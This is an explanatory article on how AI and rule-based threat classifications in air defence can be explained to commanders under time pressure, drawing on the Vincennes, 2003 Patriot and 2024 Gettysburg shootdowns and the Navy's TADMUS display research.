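# Explaining an AI system's threat classification to a military commander under time pressure

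## What a threat classification is, and how long a commander has to question it

A threat classification is a label or score for how likely a detected object is to be hostile and dangerous. Warships, air defence batteries and military headquarters use software to produce these classifications from radar, sonar and camera data, because a crew cannot examine every object by hand when there are many. The software is usually a decision support system, which informs or recommends while a person decides whether to fire. Many older systems follow explicit rules written by engineers. Newer ones often use machine learning, in which a program learns from examples how to sort objects, using a method that even its designers may find hard to understand.

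A commander who receives the label "hostile" may want a reason before acting on it. Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to supply such reasons. Much of it concerns loans, bail and medical advice, where the person deciding has time to stop and read, but a commander under air attack often does not. The usefulness of an explanation then depends on which question the commander is asking and how many seconds remain.

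### From contact to engagement

When a ship's radar first detects an approaching aircraft, the crew has a contact, an object that a sensor has detected but that may not yet have an identity. Further echoes reveal its movement, and the combat system opens a track, which records the contact's position, speed, height and identity over time. Several sensors may detect the same aircraft. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007), a review of ground-based air defence, describes how software builds a track for each sensor and then fuses these into one system track. If the software mistakenly fuses the echoes of two aircraft, every later step uses the track of an aircraft that does not exist.

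The next step is identification. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2017), the US doctrine on air defence, describes two methods. Positive identification uses physical evidence such as a visual sighting, the contact's electronic emissions or its point of origin. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. Procedural identification uses the aircraft's conduct, so one that keeps to the agreed route, height and time counts as friendly, and one that breaks the rules may count as hostile if nobody has identified it positively. A logic tree called the ID matrix then sorts the track into a category such as friendly, neutral, unknown or hostile.

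A valid IFF reply is good evidence of a friend, but a missing reply proves little, since the transponder may be broken, switched off or absent. In December 2024, after faults in IFF and a data link, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet that was tagged "unknown", according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

Some weapon systems, including Patriot batteries and ships with the Aegis combat system, can assign identities automatically. In their doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say this speeds up identification and reduces the crew's work, but warn that it can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians or mistakenly protecting an enemy. The same doctrine permits "formation assessment", in which one aircraft's identity is also assigned to others that appear to be flying with it. A commander would surely want to know when an aircraft has been labeled "hostile"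 only because it appears to be flying with another hostile aircraft.

In the systems that Roux and van Vuuren describe, typically only tracks labeled unknown or hostile then go to threat evaluation, where software ranks them and proposes a weapon for each. An enemy aircraft mislabeled "friendly" would therefore get no threat score, and no explanation of the scores would show that it was missing.

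A unit needs separate permission to fire. US doctrine distinguishes commit authority, which lets a unit prepare to engage (for example, by sending a fighter to intercept), from engagement authority, which lets it attack. Before an attack, the evidence must meet the standard of combat identification, which means characterising the contact accurately enough to support the decision to engage. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records that a 2023 edition of the doctrine changed one word of that definition.

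Several people handle the track. In a ground-based battery, sensor operators filter the incoming data, and an air picture manager can change a track's recorded hostility or aircraft type. A fire control operator receives the ranked threats and sends the engagement order, and the operator of a gun or missile unit carries it out. A warship divides the work similarly. The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training* places an air tracker and an identification operator under a tracking supervisor, who reports to the ship's weapons coordinator. Above them, a tactical action officer can give the order to fire on the captain's behalf.

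They work in a combat information center, the ship's control room. Liebhaber and Feher (2002), in *Air Threat Assessment*, cite an earlier report that a typical center had more than 20 consoles and up to eight interface formats, and add that crews recorded critical data by hand on a whiteboard or notepad. A label therefore passes through several programs and several people before it reaches the commander. An explanation of the classifier covers only one of those steps, so the commander cannot see that an operator changed the identity field a minute earlier unless the display also keeps a history of the track.

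### Identity, intent and threat

The word "hostile" combines three properties that need different evidence. Identity is what the contact is, such as an airliner, a friendly fighter or an enemy bomber. Intent is what its crew or controller means to do. Threat is the harm the contact can do to whatever the commander is defending.

The threat an aircraft poses can easily differ from what its identity suggests. An enemy transport plane flying home poses little threat, while a hijacked airliner is civilian but may be flown with hostile intent and pose a grave threat. Roux and van Vuuren report that air defence systems usually rate threat by combining capability with intent. They consider capability, which includes weapons and distance from the defended site, fairly easy to assess. Analysts infer intent, often subjectively, from speed, heading, height, evasive movement or the use of a fire control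 radar (the kind that guides weapons).

A contact's identity is already a fact when the question is asked, even if nobody on board knows it, whereas its intent concerns the future and no sensor measures it. This matters because US commanders have both a right and a duty to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, so a commander may have to act on a contact whose identity is still unknown. If the three properties are merged into a single score, the commander cannot tell which of them is in doubt and therefore what to check.

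### Four meanings of "why"

"Why is this contact hostile?" can also mean several different questions. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) sorts the questions that users ask into nine categories, based on interviews with 20 designers of AI products at IBM. Four of these categories match what a commander may mean. The example answers below are about one imagined contact.

| The question behind "why" | An illustrative answer | What the commander could compare it with |
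|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered? | High speed, falling height and the missing IFF reply raised the score most | A second sensor's readings |
| Which rule produced the label? | Unknown aircraft, outside every air lane, closing above 450 knots | The identification criteria in force |
| How often are such calls right? | In trials, 95 of 100 tracks with this label were hostile | Test records, read before the watch |
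| What would change the answer? | A valid IFF reply or a turn away would lower the score | A repeated query, a radio call, the next radar sweeps |

An answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. A list of influential inputs doesn't show how often the system is wrong. A success rate gives no information specific to this aircraft, and it also changes with the surroundings. Suppose a classifier catches 95 per cent of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. If half of all tracks are hostile, 95 per cent of its "hostile" labels are correct. If only one track in a hundred is hostile, as might happen near a busy civil air route, only about 16 per cent of the same classifier's "hostile" labels are correct. Moving the ship can therefore be enough to upset the system's calibration, which is the match between its stated confidence and the share of its answers that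 are right.

The fourth question is useful in practice because its answer identifies something the crew can still do. Officers can prepare for the second and third by studying rules and test records before any contact appears.

### Kinds of explanation

Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, divide the technical methods into two groups. One uses an interpretable model, whose calculation a person can follow. Liebhaber and Feher's threat model is an example. It starts from a baseline rating for the type of aircraft and adjusts it for each cue. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. An officer can therefore see which cue raised the rating and by how much.

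The other camp keeps an opaque model and uses a second method to explain its output afterwards, which is called a post-hoc explanation. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a saliency map, which marks the regions of an image that most affected the result. On a camera picture of a vehicle, it might highlight the turret.

A second method used to explain a classifier can misdescribe it. Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation reports what actually drove the model's output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice. A model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions while naming a factor that the model never used. A hypothetical military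 equivalent is a classifier that uses only speed and height. If most hostile aircraft in its training data came from the north, the explanation "it came from the north" could match nearly every output.

A network with millions of learned weights holds no list of reasons to read out, which is why people use post-hoc methods to explain it. It turns the radar data into numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers to produce a score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Single artificial neurons respond to several unrelated features (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025), so no one neuron stands for an idea such as "closing fast". Researchers can now separate some of these mixtures, but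 *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the leading technique mainly identifies what a network represents at one point, not necessarily how later layers use it.

A checkable reason is one that the commander can compare with information from outside the classifier. An officer can check "The aircraft is 20 km outside the air lane" against a chart, but has no outside source for checking "Speed contributed 40 per cent of the score". The idea comes from *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), which argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. The paper uses the example of software that solves a maze. If the software draws the path out, the user can trace it in moments, but if it only reports that a path exists, the user must trust it or solve the maze.

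Fok and Weld tabulated 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The team also did better in three others, but it did so even without the explanations. This pattern suggests that verification helps, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed it, so this is closer to a hypothesis that fits past results than a test of one. The tasks, such as trivia questions and loan decisions, were also very different from work in a control room.

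Fok and Weld call faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, while Rudin holds that people cannot trust a model whose explanations may be false. For a commander, checking a reason helps most when the reason is also faithful. Suppose the display gives "outside the air lane" as its reason, and the chart shows the aircraft inside it. If the classifier relied on that input, the commander should reject the label. If the reason was only a plausible explanation, the label may still be right, and the commander has learned little about it.

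"Hostile" labels are also hard to verify because they often rest on the absence of several signs that a contact is friendly, whereas a single positive fact can support a "friendly" label. A missing IFF reply, for example, does not prove that the contact is an enemy.

### The time budget

The time budget is the number of seconds between a usable track and the last moment when a decision can still have an effect. A rough calculation for a missile flying just above the sea shows its scale, using illustrative figures that describe no particular weapon.

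The Earth's curvature hides a low missile until it comes over the radar horizon. With heights in metres, the distance to that horizon in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height). A radar 15 m above the water therefore detects a missile at 5 m from about 25.2 km. Suppose the defending interceptor averages 900 m/s and must hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship. Then:

time budget = (horizon − 5 km) ÷ missile speed − 5 km ÷ interceptor speed

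The interceptor takes 5.6 seconds to fly 5 km. A missile at 300 m/s takes about 67 seconds to get from the horizon to the 5 km line, which leaves 62 seconds for everything else. At 700 m/s, it takes 29 seconds, which leaves 23.

The radar also needs several sweeps to form a track. If that takes 8 seconds, the commander has 54 seconds against the slower missile and 15 against the faster one. Reading a 40-word explanation takes about 10 seconds. That leaves 44 seconds against the slower missile, enough for a query or a second look, but only 5 against the faster one to check what the explanation says. Doubling the radar's height to 30 m moves the horizon out to nearly 32 km and adds 9 seconds against the faster missile, nearly the time it takes to read the explanation.

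Giving orders and readying the weapon also take time. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* reconstructs an accidental launch from a US warship in October 1992, during an exercise that some of the crew thought was real. One operator reported that the launcher mount needed 45 seconds to respond. The tactical action officer gave his order about a minute later, and the first missile launched more than a minute and a half after that order. A crew expecting attack would be quicker, and modern systems can automate much of the sequence. But a sequence that slow would have used up either time budget before anyone asked for a reason.

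High-flying aircraft allow more time. The same radar has a line of sight of more than 400 km to an aircraft at 10,000 m, so the commander's time is counted from when the contact first looks suspicious. If an aircraft flying at 250 m/s turns towards the ship from 40 km away, and the 5 km limit still applies, the commander has a little over two minutes.

On land, a commander can have even more time. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an imagined case in which an officer guards a military camp with the help of an AI threat display. The display shows the system's confidence and the importance of each input, and the officer can open the aerial images behind the assessment. As a vehicle turns towards the camp, a second camera shows people on a truck, and the system detects weapons. The officer may still gather more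 information before deciding. A truck 5 km away, travelling at 50 km/h, would take six minutes to arrive.

Staff who review lists of fixed targets may have minutes or hours, since a building will normally still be there after a second analyst has looked at the photographs. They can read a long explanation and trace it to its sources. The limit on their time is more often the length of the list. An officer with 80 targets to approve in an hour has 45 seconds for each, less than the ship's commander has against the slower missile.

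## Three mistaken engagements: USS Vincennes, Patriot and USS Gettysburg

US forces shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a British and an American jet in 2003, and another American jet in 2024. Each time, they mistook the aircraft for an attacker. Military investigators examined all four losses, so there is a public record of what the sensors measured, what the crews believed and how long they had.

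The Aegis combat system on the two cruisers and the Patriot batteries on land used radar measurements, radio replies and rules that people had written, and the crews did much of the interpreting themselves. None of these systems was a modern learned classifier, so an unreadable neural network cannot account for any of the failures. For each engagement, one can ask which fact would have changed the decision, whether the system had that fact, and whether an explanation could have shown it in time.

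### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian military. About seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and his report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1988), compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's track second by second. Times below are GMT, and a nautical mile is 1.85 km.

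| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Height on the tapes (feet) | In the control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | The radar detects an aircraft over Bandar Abbas |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable; the flight is 27 minutes late |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The supervisor reports a military IFF reply and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles; one officer suggests an airliner |
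| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 | The captain holds fire; warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of falling height soon follow |
| 06:54:05 | 12 | About 12,400 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | Two missiles leave the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missiles hit |

The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off to impact, but the captain, Will Rogers, heard that it was descending. When it was about 15 miles away, an operator called the tactical information coordinator began reporting over the internal voice circuit that it was losing height, although his own console showed the figure rising. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have read out the distance, which was falling, and his listeners took it for the height, or that he might have mixed up the two numbers. Navy medical staff who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment",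 in which people under stress unconsciously bend new information to fit the attack they already expect.

Mistaken accounts of the aircraft's flight persisted after the engagement. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet when it was 6 miles away, but it passed through that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first announced that the aircraft had been diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and was outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted both claims.

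The crew believed the aircraft was a fighter largely because of one IFF reply. IFF has several modes, and the airliner answered only in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. The identification supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that intelligence reports linked to Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, but his IFF readout accepted replies only from a chosen distance, which did not update as the track moved. For almost 90 seconds, the symbol on his screen followed the airliner while the readout still accepted replies from the airfield. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply. The ship's main computer, which matched IFF replies to tracks, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

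Track numbers were another possible source of error. The Vincennes first reported the aircraft as track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the frigate USS Sides was using. A British warship soon gave 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. At 06:52 an operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds, and he would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that finding does not cover someone looking up the old number.

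An operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched. Those screens could show a track's course, speed and identity but not its current height. The chief air adviser's screen showed the 20-mile-wide civil air corridor as a single line. Rogers counted the aircraft's position, three or four miles off the centre, against it. The track's earlier label, "unknown assumed enemy", also rested on little evidence, since standing orders told ships to apply it to every track from Iran.

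Rogers might have held fire if he had known that the aircraft was climbing and had sent no military IFF reply. The computer held the evidence for both, and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on it alone. Rogers knew of the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided. If the display had shown the word "climbing" beside the track, he could have read it in a second. According to General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, Rogers's air adviser had the height on the console in front of him but passed on the spoken reports without checking it.

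Explaining only the label would have been less useful, because a truthful answer to "Why is this an F-14?" was "Because of a Mode II reply", which would only have made Rogers more certain. To expose the mistake, the answer also had to include where the reply came from and that it had come only once, minutes earlier.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that correcting either error would have changed the outcome, because an unidentified aircraft would still have been approaching during a gun battle without answering radio warnings. Its pilot, busy with the climb, probably never heard them. Crowe added that Iranian fighters had sent no IFF replies at all during fighting that April, so the absence of a military reply proved little.

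His argument is strong on IFF but weaker on height, because Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited, apparently because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. Rogers was still weighing evidence when the reports of a descent began, only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF readout follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether a contact was ascending or descending. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy later funded research on displays that set out the evidence behind a threat assessment.

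### Patriot, March and April 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Its software compares an object's flight with stored criteria and labels it as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. Drawing on more than 35 years' experience with the system as an Army psychologist, Hawley (2017) describes two operating modes in *Patriot Wars*. A battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, while one in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it.

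Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot watches lower and more crowded airspace, where classification errors are more likely. Hawley calls the logic "brittle", meaning it handles ambiguous cases badly, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for people to take part in every step, and the Army came home confident in it.

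On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that the battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. The RAF's board of inquiry found that contributory factors included the failure of the Tornado's IFF and the wide criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament. The Cove, an Australian Army website, explains that the criteria were broad enough for a jet to match because they covered missiles from around the world.

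FlightGlobal (2004) reports a suspected power failure in the Tornado's IFF equipment, which seemed to the crew to be working normally. A separate FlightGlobal article says the Patriot battery was isolated because parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. Both articles say the battery was in "autonomous" mode, which here means working without a link to headquarters and is different from the automatic firing mode.

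Knowing that the object was a friendly aircraft would have changed this decision, but nothing in the battery's data identified it as one. The system held the measurements and the criteria, so it could have accurately explained its label by stating that the flight path matched an anti-radiation missile and that the object had not answered IFF. A more useful explanation would have added that an aircraft coming in to land could also match the criteria.

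The accounts differ on whether the crew had time to use such a warning. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide, barely enough to read a short explanation. The Cove reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the destruction of the jet. The two figures may measure different intervals. With a working link, the battery could have asked another unit about the track within three minutes.

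US Central Command found no negligence. Its investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in what they took to be self-defence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire until somebody had taken a second look and made a launcher ready. On 2 April, according to Hawley, the system reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, his order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

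Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. According to Central Command's version, summarised in a press report in the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the jet for a missile and the headquarters repeated the mistake. In Hawley's 2017 account, electromagnetic interference created a false missile track, and the interceptor flew towards it, searched with its own seeker and found the F-18, which happened to be nearby. In another account in the same database, a reporter with a Patriot unit said that some "missiles" detected during the war were friendly aircraft and others did not exist.

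The two possible errors call for different explanations. If the software misclassified a real jet, a list of the features it had matched might have given an alert officer some reason for doubt. If the track was a phantom, its features may have matched a missile well, and the officer needed to know that the radar was picking up interference.

The tactical director also needed to know that "ready" now meant "fire", a fact unrelated to the label. The system already held the mode setting, and a display could have stated its consequence in a few words. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the engagement after launch, when the board thought there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

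#### Why 18 per cent of engagements were friendly fire

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in this phase of the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley calculated in 2007 that friendly fire made up 18 per cent of these engagements. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share is wide, from about 2 to 52 per cent.

A high share of mistaken engagements is still easy to explain. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If Patriot units wrongly engaged only one flight in 20,000, they would make about two mistaken engagements alongside the nine correct ones, or 18 per cent of the total. As with the imagined classifier near a busy air route, rare errors make up a large share of the alarms when nearly every aircraft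 is friendly.

Patriot crews had little preparation for such errors. The Board found that the Army had trained them to trust the software and that the system operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks. Operational tests had already revealed errors in classifying tracks, but Hawley found that operators' training had not covered these errors. He describes a culture of "trusting the system without question" and training that drilled routines instead of judgment.

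An explanation helps only someone who is prepared to doubt the system's classification. A crew with this training might well have taken any plausible reason as confirmation. Later experiments directly tested what makes people rely on identification aids. After the war, the Army began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

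### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was helping to protect the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. That night the carrier's strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. At about 23:25 GMT on 21 December (22 December local time), the Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier, mistaking them for anti-ship missiles. It shot down the first, whose crew ejected and survived. The missile fired at the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

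A year later, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributed the shootdown to a lack of integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the strike group. That summary does not mention faulty equipment, which features heavily in the 152-page investigation.

One fault was in Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share positions and identities. Marine Corps Times reports that it failed from about 18:00 until just after 21:00 GMT. Meanwhile the Houthis responded to American air strikes sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The sailors and officers on watch aboard the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

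Other sources of information were also weak. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning that night's air strikes.

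IFF was the worst problem. Crew members told investigators about frequent faults: the display showed old IFF data, replies did not appear, or the system failed to match replies with tracks from the network that combines several ships' radar data. Nobody had properly reported these failures up the chain of command, and the watchstanders did not know that IFF was not working. A crew that believes its IFF is working will naturally treat a missing reply as a sign of an enemy.

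The crew needed to know that the jets were friendly or, failing that, that their means of identifying friendly aircraft had broken down. Some equipment in the strike group did show the jets as friendly. At 23:25 the group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had identified as a missile, Marine Corps Times reports, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain still did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

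The second fact was available much earlier, because the faults had been recurring for weeks. The crew could have learned of them before the jets appeared, without using any time during the engagement. An explanation of the label would probably have amounted to "unidentified, approaching, no friendly reply", which would have described the data on the screen accurately without revealing the fault.

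Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", TWZ reports. They accepted that his team had been unable to restore his grasp of the situation and that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. But they concluded that he could have understood and reduced both the equipment faults and the crew's lack of proficiency. The Navy replaced him early in 2025. It also found that the IFF fault affected other ships, and an officer said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident fixing deficiencies in Aegis.

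The Gettysburg's captain took the blame even though his equipment was failing. In 1988, Fogarty had found that Rogers acted prudently, although the Vincennes's computer held the right data. The circumstances differed in many ways, including that Rogers was fighting a surface battle. Still, the Gettysburg verdict implies that a commander is responsible for knowing which sensors are unreliable, and an explanation that omits their condition does not help him do that.

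### Wrong inferences and wrong inputs

A wrong inference is a mistaken conclusion from accurate data. Patriot may have measured the Tornado accurately, but its criteria were too broad to distinguish a jet from a missile. When an input is wrong or missing, the rule may be sound, but the data are false, out of date or absent, like the identities that never reached the Gettysburg's crew. An engagement can involve both faults, as the Tornado's did once its IFF had failed.

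Explaining an inference can expose a bad rule, but it can expose a bad input only if the explanation also reports the state of the sensors. Suppose, for example, that enemy aircraft never send a valid IFF reply and that friendly aircraft fail to send one 5 per cent of the time. A missing reply is then 20 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend, so it multiplies the odds that the contact is hostile by 20. If the ship's own IFF equipment has broken down completely, however, it detects no replies from friendly aircraft either. The multiplier falls to 1, and the missing reply should not affect the label.

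In both situations the explanation would read "no IFF reply". It could match the classifier's calculation exactly and still mislead the commander, because the calculation assumes that the equipment works. The table's wording is invented, but it shows how little a display would need to add. The F/A-18 row follows Hawley's account of a phantom track.

| Engagement | Reason for the label | What the state of the inputs would add |
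|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Military IFF reply | Received once, four minutes ago, from the distance of the airfield |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Flight matches an anti-radiation missile; no IFF reply | No link to headquarters; friendly IFF often fails |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | Flight matches a ballistic missile | Radar interference; no other sensor confirms the track |
| Gettysburg | Unidentified and approaching; no friendly reply | IFF display faulty; Link 16 down for three hours this evening |

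Such reports have limits. A battery cannot test an aircraft's transponder, and the Tornado's own crew did not know that theirs had failed. In such a case, a display can show only the general failure rate. The Defense Science Board found that Mode IV, a military IFF mode, had performed very poorly in Iraq and in many earlier exercises, so the Army had grounds to warn crews before the war. Repeated warnings also lose their effect. The Gettysburg's IFF failed so often that the crew might have stopped noticing a fault message unless it appeared beside the label that depended on the IFF.

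Sensor reports would not have revealed the false descent on the Vincennes either, because the radar was working and the error came from what an operator said. Rogers needed to see the measured altitude next to the label so that he could compare it with what he was hearing.

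## A US Navy display that listed the evidence for and against a threat

After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Navy began a research programme on how stress affects decisions in a ship's control room. The programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), ran through the 1990s with funding from the Office of Naval Research. It produced training courses and a prototype display for the captain and the tactical action officer. A panel on the display, called Basis for Assessment, listed the evidence for and against treating a contact as a threat.

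Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, give the opposite mistake as another reason for the programme. In 1987 the captain of the frigate USS Stark decided not to engage an approaching aircraft that he believed was harmless, and its attack killed members of his crew. A display that only made officers slower to fire could have made another such loss more likely.

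### Matching patterns and building stories

The designers started from a study of how officers on Aegis cruisers judge a contact. Kaempf, Wolf and Miller had examined 14 real incidents and found 183 decisions, 103 about what was happening and 80 about what to do. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that 87 per cent of the work of assessing the situation was feature matching, in which officers compare a contact with patterns they know from experience. Another 12 per cent was story building, in which officers construct a causal account to connect facts that conflict or are incomplete. The idea of story building comes from research on jurors, who arrange trial evidence into a narrative and choose the verdict that fits it.

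Hutchins and colleagues put story building at 13 per cent, but either figure amounts to only about a dozen of the 103 judgments. An officer who recognises a pattern at once has little use for a written list of evidence. The list suits the few cases where no pattern fits, which are probably the ones where officers most easily make mistakes.

Officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but many aircraft fly in between. A low aircraft may slow down to collect better targeting data or for an innocent reason. With full information, an officer would weigh about 12 variables like height and speed, often for several aircraft at once.

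The researchers first tested six pairs of experienced officers on a simulation of the Navy's existing displays. Each pair worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes. The researchers counted a mean of 14 serious errors, defined as errors that could cause deaths or significant political embarrassment. On average, the officers took only half the actions required by their rules of engagement, which set out when a crew may or must warn, target or attack a contact. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept to their first assessment of a contact regardless of what they learned later.

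Most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to defend the ship against an aircraft already within missile range. Only two were wrong engagements, and the raters counted these as errors because the officers had skipped identification or warnings, not necessarily because they had chosen the wrong target. The main problem in the simulator was therefore overload, which can happen even when every label on the screen is correct.

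### What the panel showed

In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison distinguish two kinds of display. A command display gives an instruction, such as "engage", without the reasons. A status display shows the situation that would justify the instruction. The designers mostly chose status displays because an officer told only to "engage" would have to work out the reasons before obeying. Officers who reviewed early designs had also asked for the raw data.

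The upper half of the screen was for quick decisions about whether to shoot. It plotted the selected aircraft's height and distance over time and marked the ranges of the aircraft's weapons and the ship's. A later version added an arrow beside the height figure to show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, which the Vincennes's captain had needed to know.

The Basis for Assessment panel was in the lower half of the display, with the other panels for slower analysis. The officer chose a hypothesis (threat, non-threat or unknown), and the panel listed the supporting evidence, the counter-evidence, the assumptions the officer would have to accept and any missing information. It showed the same data that the software had used for its own assessment, so the explanation was faithful and not a later reconstruction.

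The assumptions were the most useful part of the display for checking a threat assessment. To call an aircraft a threat, for example, an officer may have to assume that it carries a weapon. Once the screen lists that assumption, the officer can send a friendly aircraft to look for one.

### One aircraft, two stories

In *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, Rummel (1995) showed a forerunner of the panel to seven captains and nine tactical action officers. Its mock-up screens included an aircraft, track number 7013, flying at 553 knots and 10,500 feet. The aircraft was approaching a keep-out zone at 10:15 and descending rapidly by 10:18. It came within the range of an Exocet anti-ship missile at 10:20 and turned towards the ship at 10:21.

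The earlier display showed three possible intentions side by side: attack, harassment and an aircraft in distress. It listed only the supporting evidence for each. The table below puts attack and distress in the later panel's format. The supporting evidence and assumptions come from Rummel's mock-up, and the other rows are illustrative.

| | Attack | Aircraft in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Likely fighter; off the commercial route; no response to warnings | Constant course; moderate speed; no fire control radar detected |
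| Evidence against | No fire control radar detected | Likely fighter; off the commercial route; no response to warnings |
| Unknown | Whether it carries a missile | Whether the pilot can hear the warnings |
| Assumptions | Its fire control radar has failed | Its IFF, radio and navigation have all failed |
| What the crew could do | Send a fighter to look for weapons | Call on another frequency; look for signs of damage |

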